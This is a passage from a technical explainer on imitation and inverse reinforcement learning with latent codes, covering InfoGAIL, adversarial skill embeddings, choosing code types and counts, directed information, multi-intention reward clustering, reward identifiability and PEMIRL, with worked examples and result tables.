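Li and colleagues call the full method "InfoGAIL", but no policy in this experiment had a latent code, so the distances are no evidence for the information term. They do support the other changes, since the distance fell by 16% without the replay buffer, 8% without the added reward and 4% without the Wasserstein loss. The full method drove only 2% farther than the human driver, and this lead disappears without the added reward. The experiment also does not show whether the Wasserstein loss helps to preserve several modes, which was one reason for adopting it.

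The paper appeared at the NIPS conference in 2017. One NIPS reviewer found it hard to separate the main contribution, the latent code, from the many other techniques. Another questioned the claim that the method learns end to end from images, because the policy also receives the car's speed, recent actions and damage. A third pointed out that the driving tests covered only two code values.

### Signs of failure and their remedies

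One of the two warning signs Hausman and colleagues describe is a discriminator that classifies nearly everything correctly. A policy learns from differences in reward between its actions. In the extreme case, the discriminator puts every rollout in the same class with the same reward, which leaves no gradient for imitation. But the information term can still vary, so the policy may keep making its codes more distinct without becoming more like the demonstrators.

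Hausman and colleagues considered the Wasserstein loss as a remedy for a discriminator that separates demonstrations from policy behaviour too easily, but they had the most success adding Gaussian noise to the discriminator's inputs. Suppose demonstrated steering angles cluster around 0 and the policy's around 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.02. A discriminator can separate them almost perfectly. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 makes the clusters overlap and lowers the best possible accuracy to about 69%. The reward then changes smoothly as the policy's steering approaches the demonstrated value. Hausman and colleagues reduced the noise as the policy improved, which lets the discriminator detect finer differences later in training.

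The other sign is a high or rising loss in Q, which means that the code is hard to predict from behaviour. The policy has probably collapsed to a single behaviour that it repeats for every code. For comparison, a Q that has learned nothing has a loss of 1 bit (0.69 nats) for two equally likely code values and 1.58 bits (1.10 nats) for three. A weak Q also produces a high loss, so it is worth checking whether rollouts under different codes look different.

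If the codes have collapsed, Hausman and colleagues recommend raising the information weight, λ, or adding more noise to the discriminator's inputs. Both strengthen the information term relative to the imitation reward. But a large λ can make undemonstrated behaviour worthwhile, as in the earlier example of the two conflicting rewards. Noise hides small deviations from the demonstrations, and the policy can then use those deviations to signal its code.

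### Adversarial skill embeddings and later changes

InfoGAIL's driving policy had three actions and two codes. *ASE* (adversarial skill embeddings; Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applied the same combination of rewards to a simulated humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, a sword and a shield. The data were 187 motion-capture clips, about 30 minutes in total, without labels for the type of movement. Training used over 10 billion samples, equivalent to about ten years of simulated time, and took about ten days on one graphics processor.

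Motion capture records poses but not the joint commands behind them, so the discriminator and Q receive two successive states instead of a state and an action. The code is a point on the surface of a sphere in 64 dimensions. A Gaussian code is unbounded, and values far from the centre, which are rare in training, can produce unnatural movement. Q also outputs a point on the sphere, and the information reward depends on the cosine of the angle between this prediction and the true code. With the information weight of 0.5 that Peng and colleagues used, this reward ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 nats (−0.72 to 0.72 bits) per step, leaving out a constant.

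They made three other changes to the recipe:

- **The code changes during an episode.** With a fixed code, the policy could settle into the first behaviour and ignore any later code. ASE holds each code for between 1 and 150 steps, or up to five seconds, and then draws another.
- **A gradient penalty replaces weight clipping.** It discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply around the motion data. The loss is again the original logarithmic one, and the discriminator and Q share a network, as in InfoGAN.
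- **A diversity term compares actions directly.** For two random codes in the same state, it encourages the KL divergence between the policy's action distributions to match the distance between the codes. Nearby codes should then produce similar actions, and distant codes different ones.

To test the result, Peng and colleagues froze the policy and trained a second one to solve new tasks by choosing codes. Unlike the driving distances, these scores do measure the contribution of the information term. They run from 0 to 1:

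| Task | Neither term | No information term | No diversity term | Full ASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touch a target with the sword | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Move at a set speed | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Move one way while facing another | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Go to a location | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Knock over an object | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Removing the information term lowered every score, while removing the diversity term made little difference. Policies trained from scratch did better than ASE on every task except touching the target, but often by moving unnaturally. Peng and colleagues also matched 1,000 rollouts to their most similar clips. Rollouts from full ASE were spread fairly evenly over the clips, but without the information and diversity terms, a large share matched a single clip of the character standing idle. Peng and colleagues acknowledge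 that ASE still suffers from mode collapse and does not capture all the variety in a large dataset.

Several later methods address this by tying codes to particular recordings. In *CALM*, Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) train an encoder that turns a motion clip into a code, together with the policy that acts on it. A user can then request a movement by supplying an example. According to *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), this encoder and a discriminator that also receives the code reduce ASE's mode collapse. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) trains the code predictor on demonstrations with skill labels, which fix the codes' meanings in advance, whereas in InfoGAIL they emerge during training. The policy earns more reward when the predicted code is closer to that of the requested skill.

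*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* keeps ASE's information term but changes the discriminator. The new discriminator adds noise to a pair of successive states and predicts that noise twice, once as if the pair came from the data and once as if it came from the policy. The smaller error indicates the more likely source. The researchers judged by eye that the resulting motion was closer to the data. For use on a real four-legged robot, they also set limits on quantities such as the force of the feet on the ground. Breaking a limit can cut off all future reward, and larger violations are more likely to do so.

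More recent work drops the information term. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control*, compared their method with ASE on two hours of combat recordings. With random codes, the ASE character stayed upright but mostly repeated small arm swings. They attribute such collapse to the adversarial reward, which favours a few behaviours that score well. Their method first trains a controller to follow the recordings, then trains a policy with a spherical code to copy that controller. An additional loss makes nearby codes produce similar actions. With random codes, 99.8% of 1,000 rollouts lasted ten seconds without a fall, compared with 0.1% without that loss.

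In *LUCID*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) replace ASE's code predictor and diversity term with hand-assigned codes. A simulated humanoid moves objects around a room, and a rule selects the code for each phase of the work, such as fetching, carrying or releasing an object. Part of the code remains random to allow variation within a phase. They compared this version with one whose codes had no assigned meaning. In both, a separate classifier identified which of five codes was active from the movement, with accuracies of 0.86 and 0.95 where chance is 0.2. Yet none of the unassigned codes made the humanoid lift an object for a sustained period. A second policy that chose among the codes placed two objects correctly in 74.2% of episodes with assigned codes and in none with unassigned codes.

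## Choosing the code: type, number of values, frequencies and duration

Before training, the researcher must choose what kind of variable the code is, how many values it can take, how often each value occurs, and how long each value lasts. The basic method keeps these choices fixed during training. They determine which ways of dividing the demonstrations can receive the full information reward, so a poor choice can lead the codes to capture something other than the demonstrators' real differences.

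### Categorical and continuous codes

A categorical code takes one of K separate values, while a continuous code is a number usually drawn uniformly from a range. Hausman and colleagues used both kinds in 2017 and noted that a continuous code doesn't require choosing K in advance and leaves more room for interpolating between skills.

They compared the two on a simulated arm with two joints and either two or four targets around it. The demonstrations showed the arm reaching for each target. The training data consisted of shuffled state-action pairs, so nothing recorded which pairs came from the same reach. The categorical code had as many values as there were targets, and the continuous code ranged from −1 to 1. The trained policies reached this many targets:

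| Targets | Code | With the information term | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Categorical | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Continuous | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Categorical | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | Continuous | 2 | 2 |

With two targets, the categorical codes began to separate after about 1,000 training iterations.

The continuous code failed on four targets even though the objective favours reaching all four equally often, which would have matched the demonstrations better and let the code carry at least 2 bits instead of 1. Hausman and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of the task. One likely obstacle is that a network's output tends to change gradually with a continuous input, so some codes between those for one target and those for the next will make the arm reach into the gap, where no demonstration ends. Covering two targets requires one such transition, and covering four requires at least three.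 Longhini and colleagues also found categorical codes easier to learn and more stable.

Continuous codes are better suited to differences of degree, such as speed or length of stride. *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of code to train a four-legged robot on motion capture of real dogs. A categorical code selects walk, pace, trot, canter or jump, and a continuous one varies the style within each. Varying the continuous code changed how the robot's calf joints moved. A small number of labels fixed the meaning of the categorical code, but the continuous one had no set meaning, so the researchers had a second policy learn how to use it.

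Hausman and colleagues also tested categorical codes on bodies that are harder to control. They trained a separate expert for each behaviour by reinforcement learning, then mixed the experts' data. On a two-legged walker, the policy learned to run forwards, jump and run backwards, with one code for each behaviour, and did each about as well as its expert. Without the information term, it jumped whatever the code. On a humanoid with 17 degrees of freedom, the three behaviours were running forwards, running backwards and balancing upright. The policy ran forwards and balanced almost as well as the experts, but ran backwards clearly worse. Without the information term, it balanced whatever the code.

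The information term does little to improve the weak backward run, because a clumsy backward run is as easy to tell from a forward run as a good one. Any improvement has to come from the discriminator reward.

### More codes than modes, and fewer

In the multi-target and multi-behaviour tests of the categorical code, Hausman and colleagues set K to the number of behaviours they had put into the data. They left it to future work to find that number automatically. In their test with two codes and a single target, the arm learned two routes although the demonstrations contained only one, which shows what can happen when K is too large.

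A policy that copied the demonstrations exactly would have scored 0 bits of mutual information, while two easily distinguished routes could score up to 1 bit. The researchers had thinned out the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that the policy would have produced a second route with the full data. They report that extra routes can also appear with several targets when there are more codes than targets.

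If K equally likely codes are divided evenly among M equally common modes in the data, matching codes to modes gives log₂ M bits of mutual information. This leaves an incentive of up to log₂(K/M) further bits to make codes within the same mode differ. With eight codes and four modes, the policy gets 2 bits by matching the modes and can gain a third bit by splitting each mode in two. The split may follow a real difference, such as fast and slow reaches, or one that no demonstrator intended.

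With too few codes, the policy has to group several modes under one code. Two codes can divide four equally common targets into two pairs in three ways. Each way gives the full 1 bit of mutual information and is compatible with perfect imitation, so the objective doesn't favour the pairing that a person would find natural. If the policy outputs a single bell curve of actions, it also can't choose between the two targets in a pair from the same starting position, so it may reach only one of them or aim between them.

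Matching K to the number of modes doesn't guarantee success, and a larger K is not always harmful. When Longhini and colleagues looked for codes in an already trained policy, four codes recovered only three of its four goals. Eight or sixteen codes recovered all four with one fine-tuning method, but with another the average fell to between two and two and a half goals. In *Directed-Info GAIL*, where codes can change during an episode, a hopping robot with eight available codes divided its movement into much the same phases as with four.

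Fit to held-out data might seem a more objective way to choose K. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, tried several values in a method called PRISM. It has no information term. It fits K reward functions to the demonstrations, along with a recurrent network that estimates which one is active at each step. The table gives the average log-probability of held-out actions, in nats with bits in brackets, where higher is better:

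| K | Mice in a labyrinth | Robot arm operated by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 (−1.26) | −2.52 (−3.64) |
| 2 | −0.76 (−1.10) | −1.81 (−2.62) |
| 3 | −0.65 (−0.93) | −1.43 (−2.06) |
| 4 | −0.59 (−0.85) | −1.17 (−1.68) |
| 5 | −0.55 (−0.79) | −0.97 (−1.40) |
| 6 | −0.52 (−0.75) | −0.82 (−1.19) |

The score never peaks, so it can't identify the right K. Part of the rise may occur because the network that chooses the intention receives the current action as an input, so more intentions give it more ways to fit the action on which the score depends. Sheng and colleagues settled on three intentions for the mice, partly because further gains were smaller and partly because the task had two obvious goals, water and home, besides exploration. They chose four for the robot because a fifth mostly picked out brief adjustments of the gripper. In both cases, they relied partly on whether a person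 could name the result.

### When some behaviours are rare

Demonstrations seldom contain every behaviour equally often. Driving data, for example, contain mostly ordinary road conditions and very few jaywalking pedestrians. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that standard imitation learning, which gives every state-action pair equal weight, learns common behaviour at the expense of rare behaviour. An information term with equally likely codes can instead make rare behaviour too common.

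Suppose 90% of demonstrations show behaviour A and 10% show behaviour B, with no variation within either. The code has two equally likely values. To match these frequencies while revealing as much as possible about the code, the policy should always produce A on code 1, and produce A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time on code 2. Seeing B then identifies code 2 with certainty. Seeing A leaves the odds at five to four in favour of code 1, which is 0.991 bits of uncertainty. The information is therefore

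$$1 - 0.9\times 0.991 = 0.108 \text{ bits}.$$

Alternatively, the policy can produce A on code 1 and B on code 2. This gives the full 1 bit of mutual information, but B now appears in half of all rollouts instead of a tenth. Ho and Ermon showed that, with the best possible discriminator, the GAIL loss equals a constant plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between policy and demonstrations. They omit the usual factor of one half, so their divergence is twice the standard value. The standard divergence between a 90/10 split and a 50/50 split is 0.147 bits, so separating the codes adds 2 × 0.147 = 0.294 bits to the loss.

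| | Share of B | Information | Imitation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact imitation | 10% | 0.108 bits | 0 bits |
| Clean separation | 50% | 1 bit | 0.294 bits |

Clean separation has the better total when λ(1 − 0.108) exceeds 0.294, which happens once the information weight λ is above about 0.33.

There are also policies between these two. For any λ above zero, the best policy produces B slightly too often, because a very small mismatch incurs almost no penalty but adds information. At λ = 0.1, B appears in about 12% of rollouts. The share grows to about 20% as λ approaches 0.35, then jumps to 50%.

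These values apply to the original GAIL loss. With the Wasserstein loss that Li and colleagues used, clean separation would raise the imitation loss by 0.4 times the distance between A and B, as measured by the discriminator, so the threshold would be higher for behaviours that differ more.

The example also assumes that every instance of A looks the same. Real behaviour varies, which allows a third solution. Suppose five-ninths of the A demonstrations are fast and the rest are slow. Code 1 can produce fast A (50% of the data), and code 2 can produce both slow A (40%) and B (10%), so B has no code of its own. This gives the full 1 bit without making the imitation worse, so it scores higher than both earlier solutions at every positive λ.

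Fu and colleagues observed this kind of split in the dog data, where walking is far more common than jumping. Their version of InfoGAIL, which had the information term but no labels, tended to treat fast and slow trots as separate categories. They estimate the code frequencies from the demonstrations during training instead of assuming they are equal.

If the code prior in the example is also 90/10, clean separation matches the demonstrations exactly and gives a mutual information of 0.469 bits, the maximum for such a code. But the correct frequencies fix only the sizes of the groups, so a code that picked out the slowest tenth of the data would give the same 0.469 bits as one that picked out B.

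Results from image generation suggest that this is a real limitation. Ojha, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Elastic-InfoGAN*, trained InfoGAN on five sets of images with classes of unequal size. They compared equally likely codes with codes that had the true class frequencies, and scored how well the codes agreed with the classes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Images | Equal frequencies | True frequencies |
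|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.777 | 0.783 |
| Faces | 0.666 | 0.694 |
| Cars | 0.499 | 0.451 |
| Chairs | 0.253 | 0.174 |
| Mixed objects | 0.638 | 0.549 |

The true frequencies helped a little on two sets and hurt on three. Some of the codes grouped cars by the direction they faced instead of by model.

### One code per trajectory, or several

InfoGAIL uses one code per rollout, which fits less well when the goal changes partway through. Hausman and colleagues trained an arm on separate demonstrations of grasping a block and of pushing a grasped block to a target area. The codes separated the two skills, but a person had to change the code after the arm grasped the block.

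To make such changes itself, the program needs a sequence of codes, c₁, c₂ and so on, and a rule for choosing the next one. If training maximised the mutual information between the whole sequence of codes and the whole trajectory, the code predictor would use later events to infer an earlier code. *Directed-Info GAIL* uses a different measure for this reason.

Suppose a robot arm approaches a block in the same way whether it is about to lift the block or push it. A predictor with access to the complete recording can identify the code at the first step, because the recording shows which action followed. The robot can't use this predictor to choose its code during the approach, because it hasn't lifted or pushed the block yet.

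Directed information, which *Directed-Info GAIL* takes from work by James Massey in 1990, removes the dependence on the future:

$$I(\tau\to c)=\sum_t\Big[H(c_t\,|\,c_{1:t-1})-H(c_t\,|\,c_{1:t-1},\tau_{1:t})\Big].$$

Each term measures how much seeing the trajectory up to time t reduces uncertainty about the current code, given the earlier codes. Mutual information has the same form but uses the whole trajectory τ instead of τ₁:ₜ, so directed information is never larger than mutual information. Replacing the true posterior with a code predictor again gives a lower bound. While the arm approaches the block, the first code contributes 1 bit to the mutual information and 0 bits to the directed information.

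The meaning of the directed information term depends on where the trajectory "up to time t" ends. In *Directed-Info GAIL*, it ends with the current state, before the action that the current code produces, so the term measures how well the trajectory so far predicts that code. In Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, the trajectory also includes that action and the next state. The term then also reflects the code's immediate effect on behaviour, which is closer to the purpose of the information term in InfoGAIL.

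*Directed-Info GAIL* trains in two stages:

1. An encoder takes the current state and the previous code and outputs the next code. A decoder takes the state and the new code and predicts the demonstrated action. The two networks train together on the demonstrations.
2. The encoder's weights are then frozen, and it becomes the code predictor. The policy trains with the GAIL reward plus the information term, on code sequences that the encoder finds in the demonstrations.

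The codes therefore acquire their meaning from the demonstrations in the first stage, whereas InfoGAIL's codes acquire theirs from rollouts during adversarial training.

The clearest test of the codes is the Circle-World task. Each demonstration draws a circle clockwise, then retraces it anticlockwise, so every position appears with two opposite directions of travel. With two code values, one came to represent clockwise motion and the other anticlockwise. Reversing the order of the codes made the policy draw the anticlockwise circle first, which no demonstration did.

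This result depended on an additional penalty for changing the code. Without the penalty, the codes divided the circles into semicircles. That division can also specify the policy's direction of movement if the two passes over each half have different codes, but it needs three changes of code instead of one. *Directed-Info GAIL* calls the semicircles a valid solution and describes the penalty as a way to favour divisions that match human ideas of a subtask.

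Such a penalty matters because a code that can change during an episode can divide the data in many more ways than a fixed one. A two-valued code carries at most 1 bit per episode if it stays constant, but up to 100 bits if it can change at each of 100 steps.

*Directed-Info GAIL* also reports average returns, the total reward per episode, on standard control tasks. "First stage only" is the policy before adversarial training:

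| Task | First stage only | GAIL | *Directed-Info GAIL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | −142.9 | −121.4 | −125.4 |
| Balance a pendulum | 218.8 | 1000.0 | 1000.0 |
| Hop | 499.1 | 3623.4 | 3662.1 |
| Walk | 1549.5 | 4858.0 | 5083.9 |

The method performed about as well as plain GAIL and divided hopping and walking into repeating phases such as jumping, flight and landing. However, good codes did not guarantee a good policy. When the task was to pick up an object and move it to a goal, the codes correctly separated picking from placing, but the robot failed to grasp the object. It succeeded often once the researchers added a loss that trained it to copy the demonstrated actions directly.

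When Chen, Lan and Aggarwal ran the original implementation of *Directed-Info GAIL* on hopping, walking and a task in which a four-legged robot pushes a box aside to enter a room, it scored below plain GAIL. They blame the two-stage training, because the rule for choosing codes comes from cloning and can't improve afterwards. They also object that *Directed-Info GAIL* drops the entropy of the codes from its bound. This makes little difference while the code sequences come from a frozen encoder, since that entropy is then constant. But if the rule for choosing codes were also being trained, it could maximise the remaining term by always choosing the same code.

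The paper's own method keeps an entropy term and trains both levels together. Removing the directed information lowered its average return from 3,502 to 1,841 on hopping, from 4,354 to 3,951 on walking, and from 114 to 82 on the box task. This is better evidence that directed information helps than the earlier comparison with GAIL, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

The rule for changing codes may also need to use more of the history. The encoder in *Directed-Info GAIL* receives only the current state and the previous code. In one of Sheng and colleagues' tests, a simulated agent becomes more likely to abandon its goal each time it meets a barrier, so the decision depends on a count that neither input contains. PRISM's recurrent network can track this count. PRISM estimated how much the agent valued each position after it gave up with an average error of 5.60, a modest improvement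 on the 6.12 of a method in which the next intention depends only on the current one.

Codes that change during an episode also tend to describe the structure of the task more than differences between demonstrators. On the robot data, PRISM's four intentions were approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. Nearly everyone who moves an object goes through such phases. Comparing demonstrators' strategies requires a code that lasts for the whole trajectory, even if a second code marks the phases.

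### A short decision guide

1. Start with duration. If each recording shows one strategy from beginning to end, keep the code fixed for the whole episode. If the goal changes partway through, let the code change too, but penalise frequent changes and predict each code only from the past.
2. Ask whether a halfway behaviour would make sense. Use a categorical code if it would not, as with passing on the left or right, and a continuous code if it would, as with speed. Use one of each if the data contain both kinds of difference.
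3. Watch some recordings and set K to the number of behaviours that a person can name. Then train with a few neighbouring values and watch the rollouts. If one code produces two distinct behaviours, try a larger K. If two codes differ in a way that never appears in the demonstrations, try a smaller K or a lower λ.
4. Use the true frequencies for the code prior if they are known. If they are not, extra codes can help with a rare behaviour. With ten equally likely codes, a behaviour that makes up 10% of the data can have one to itself at the right frequency. The other nine will tend to split the common behaviour, so group together any that differ only in minor ways.
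5. After training, compare how often each behaviour appears in the rollouts and in the demonstrations. If a rare behaviour has become much more common, lower λ or correct the code prior.

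## Recovering a reward function for each intention

A policy with a latent code can reproduce what each group of demonstrators did, but it does not represent what they were trying to achieve. Suppose the demonstrators in a maze go round the right-hand end of a barrier to reach a target. A policy trained on their data learns to go right and then turn towards the target. If someone moves the barrier so that the only gap is on the left, the policy still goes right and gets stuck. A reward for being close to the target would still be correct, and a new policy trained with it could find the new route. Recovering an intention therefore means learning both a policy and a reward function for each code value.

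### Clustering demonstrations by reward

An older method recovers a reward function for each intention without latent codes or an information term. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) assumes that there are K reward functions and that each demonstration follows one of them throughout. Each reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a square contains a puddle. To connect rewards with behaviour, the paper assumes that demonstrators are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value (the future reward it leads to). Such demonstrators usually pick good actions but sometimes make mistakes.

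The algorithm is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for fitting models with missing labels. It starts from random rewards and repeats two steps:

1. **Assign.** For each demonstration, multiply the prior probability of each reward by the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrated actions under that reward. Scale the products so that they add up to 1.
2. **Refit.** Set each prior to the average share of the demonstrations that its reward received. Then adjust each reward to make the demonstrations more probable, counting each one in proportion to its share.

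Suppose one current reward penalises puddles and the other ignores them. A demonstration passes three puddles and goes round each one. The assignment might look like this:

| Reward | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid puddles | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.259 | 0.74 |
| Ignore puddles | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.090 | 0.26 |

In the next refit, this demonstration has a weight of 0.74 for the first reward and 0.26 for the second. If it were three times as long, with the same pattern of detours, its weight for the first reward would be 0.98. The likelihood combines evidence from all the steps, which a code predictor that scores each step separately cannot do.

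The likelihood also makes a separate information term unnecessary. For example, drivers might each pass two slow cars, both on the same side, with half of the drivers choosing the left. Under a single reward, the second choice does not depend on the first, so each observed pattern (left-left or right-right) has a probability of at most 0.25, which is a log-likelihood of −2 bits. With one reward for each side, the probability can reach 0.5, or −1 bit. This gain of 1 bit is possible only if the two rewards differ. In GAIL, by contrast, a policy can match the pooled state-action pairs without using its code.

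Making the rewards differ does not help if the demonstrations do not differ. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested their algorithm on 12 paths through a small grid, five by an expert who avoided puddles and seven by one who ignored them. Allowed five clusters, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies of them, and it divided ambiguous paths between the experts. InfoGAIL's information term would have rewarded the policy for behaving differently under the surplus codes.

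Maximising the likelihood can still lead the algorithm to infer a preference that the path doesn't justify. In another example, a single demonstration followed one of many equally short routes to the goal and happened to miss the puddles. The algorithm inferred a dislike of puddles because this made the observed route more probable than the alternatives.

In a third test, one person drove a simulated car while imitating four drivers, who differed in whether they avoided collisions and whether they minded leaving the road. Given a new recording, the program calculated the probability of each learned reward function, averaged the functions weighted by these probabilities, and planned to maximise the result. Averaging rewards can avoid a problem with averaging actions. If the intended target is on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and the reward comes only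 on arrival, the best plan is to go left, whereas averaging the actions could lead between the two. The method did better than learning from the new recording alone or treating all the recordings as one driver's work.

Refitting requires finding the best behaviour under each candidate reward, which is practical mainly when there are few states. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most methods for multiple intentions still handle only discrete states. The researcher also has to choose K, the number of intentions. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) removes this requirement by assigning each demonstration to either an existing intention or a new one. It also replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that is partly shared across all intentions.

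### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even unlimited data may leave several rewards that fit equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future reward. In the maze, let Φ be 5 in the right-hand passage and 0 elsewhere, and let γ be 1. Entering the passage now earns an extra 5, and leaving it costs 5. Every complete route to the target has the same total as before, so the best behaviour is unchanged. Yet someone who inspected this reward might conclude that the demonstrators liked the passage.

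*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy, no algorithm that assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can tell them apart. This ambiguity is often harmless, because someone who only wants the best policy for the original environment can use any reward that has the same best policies as the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves a similar result for demonstrators who discount the future non-exponentially. If these demonstrators foresee their own later choices and episodes have limited length, their behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

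The ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the learner attaches the extra 5 to the action "go right at the junction", because it always led into the passage in the original maze. After the barrier moves, going right leads nowhere but still earns 5. A new policy could collect this reward repeatedly without ever receiving the penalty that offsets it.

A reward function may contain no information beyond the policy itself. For any policy π, a learner that maximises the reward log π(a|s) plus the entropy of its actions will reproduce π exactly. A method can therefore output a reward function without recovering a goal, and two codes with different reward functions may still have the same goal.

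### PEMIRL: a reward with a latent code

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, brought the information term into inverse reinforcement learning. Their method, PEMIRL, learns from unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks, so that one demonstration of a new task is enough to infer its reward. It trains three networks:

- The reward network, f(s,a,m), scores an action in a state, given the latent code m.
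- The inference network, q(m|τ), estimates the code from a whole trajectory. It has the same role as the code predictor Q, but PEMIRL applies it to demonstrations as well as rollouts.
- The policy, π(a|s,m), acts according to the code.

For each code, the reward network defines a distribution over trajectories, p_f(τ|m). In an environment without randomness, a trajectory's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward, so a trajectory with one more unit of reward than another is about 2.7 times as probable.

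Yu and colleagues maximise the mutual information between codes and these trajectories, subject to two conditions. For each code, the trajectories that the reward favours must match the demonstrators' trajectories, and q must match the true posterior over codes. They express each condition as a KL divergence that should be zero and add both to the objective as penalties:

$$\min_{f,q}\; -I(m;\tau) + \mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau|m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau|m))\big] + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_f(m|\tau)\,\|\,q(m|\tau))\big],$$

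where p_E is the demonstrators' distribution. The last penalty is exactly the gap between the mutual information and its usual lower bound. Combining it with the first term and dropping the constant H(m) leaves

$$\max_{f,q}\; -\mathbb{E}_m\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_E(\tau|m)\,\|\,p_f(\tau|m))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{m,\;\tau\sim p_f}\big[\log q(m|\tau)\big].$$

The first part fits the reward to the demonstrations, and the second is the information term, which Yu and colleagues gave a weight of 0.1 in their experiments.

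InfoGAIL draws its codes from a fixed prior. PEMIRL picks a demonstration, uses q to infer a code from it, and runs the policy with that code, so the demonstrations determine how often each code occurs. If a tenth of the demonstrations show a rare behaviour and q separates them from the rest, about a tenth of the rollouts will use its codes. Because q gives each demonstration a code, the discriminator can also compare rollouts and demonstrations that share a code, whereas InfoGAIL only compares the pool of all rollouts with the pool of all demonstrations.

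H(m) is constant only if the code frequencies are fixed, and here they depend on q. This means q could maximise the information term by giving every demonstration the same discrete code, as in Chen, Lan and Aggarwal's objection to *Directed-Info GAIL*. The first part of PEMIRL's objective discourages this, because a single reward fits demonstrators with different goals badly. The initial training probably helps too, because Yu and colleagues first train q together with a policy that has to imitate each demonstration from its code.

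**How the information term changes the reward.** In InfoGAIL, the information term is part of what the policy earns. In PEMIRL, it changes f, and the policy then adapts to the new f. Training uses a discriminator from an earlier method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), with the code as an added input:

$$D(s,a,m) = \frac{e^{f(s,a,m)}}{e^{f(s,a,m)} + \pi(a|s,m)}.$$

Here D is the estimated probability that the action came from a demonstration, the reverse of the convention in GAIL. Since f is the only part of D that the classifier can adjust, learning to classify also trains the reward. The policy receives log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, so it maximises the learned reward plus entropy. Yu and colleagues prove that, in an environment without randomness, the rollouts of a fully trained policy follow p_f. The program can therefore use rollouts to estimate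 the gradient of the information term with respect to the reward's parameters, θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\tau}\Big[\log q(m|\tau)\Big(\sum_t \tfrac{\partial}{\partial\theta} f(s_t,a_t,m) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\sum_t \tfrac{\partial}{\partial\theta} f(s'_t,a'_t,m)\Big)\Big].$$

The inner bracket compares a rollout τ with the average rollout under the same code. Suppose that under one code the policy visits targets A and B equally often, and that q assigns that code a probability of 0.9 after a visit to A but only 0.2 after a visit to B. The logarithms are −0.15 and −2.32 bits, so the update raises the total reward of routes to A and lowers that of routes to B. As the policy shifts towards A, the code becomes easier to infer. The estimate is unbiased only if the policy is fully trained, but in practice all three networks are still changing.

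**Limiting the ambiguity.** PEMIRL builds potential shaping into the reward network:

$$f = r(s,m) + \gamma\,h(s',m) - h(s,m).$$

The learned function h can account for shaping, so r can represent the goal. Since r depends on the state and the code but not the action, it cannot simply store the demonstrators' action probabilities.

### Testing goals by changing the environment

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on simulated tasks, with demonstrations from agents trained by reinforcement learning on known rewards. In the maze, they used 100 tasks with different targets for training and 30 for testing. They mainly compared PEMIRL with Meta-InfoGAIL, a version of InfoGAIL that also infers its code from one demonstration.

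In unchanged environments, the two methods' policies performed about equally well. PEMIRL did slightly better in the maze, scoring −7.37 to Meta-InfoGAIL's −7.66, and slightly worse with a four-legged "ant" that had to walk forwards or backwards, scoring 846 to Meta-InfoGAIL's 872. It is impossible to tell from these scores whether either method had learned the goal or only the path.

In the next test, the researchers showed each method a demonstration in the original environment, then moved the maze barrier from the left to the right, or disabled and shortened the ant's two front legs. They either reused the learned policy or trained a new one on the learned reward. For Meta-InfoGAIL, they used the discriminator's output as the reward. Meta-IL, an imitation method that infers a code, has no discriminator.

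| Method | What it carried over | Maze | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-IL | Policy | −28.61 | −27.86 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | Policy | −29.40 | −51.08 |
| PEMIRL | Policy | −28.93 | −46.77 |
| AIRL, no code | Reward | −29.07 | −76.21 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | Reward | −29.72 | −38.73 |
| PEMIRL | Reward | **−9.04** | **152.62** |
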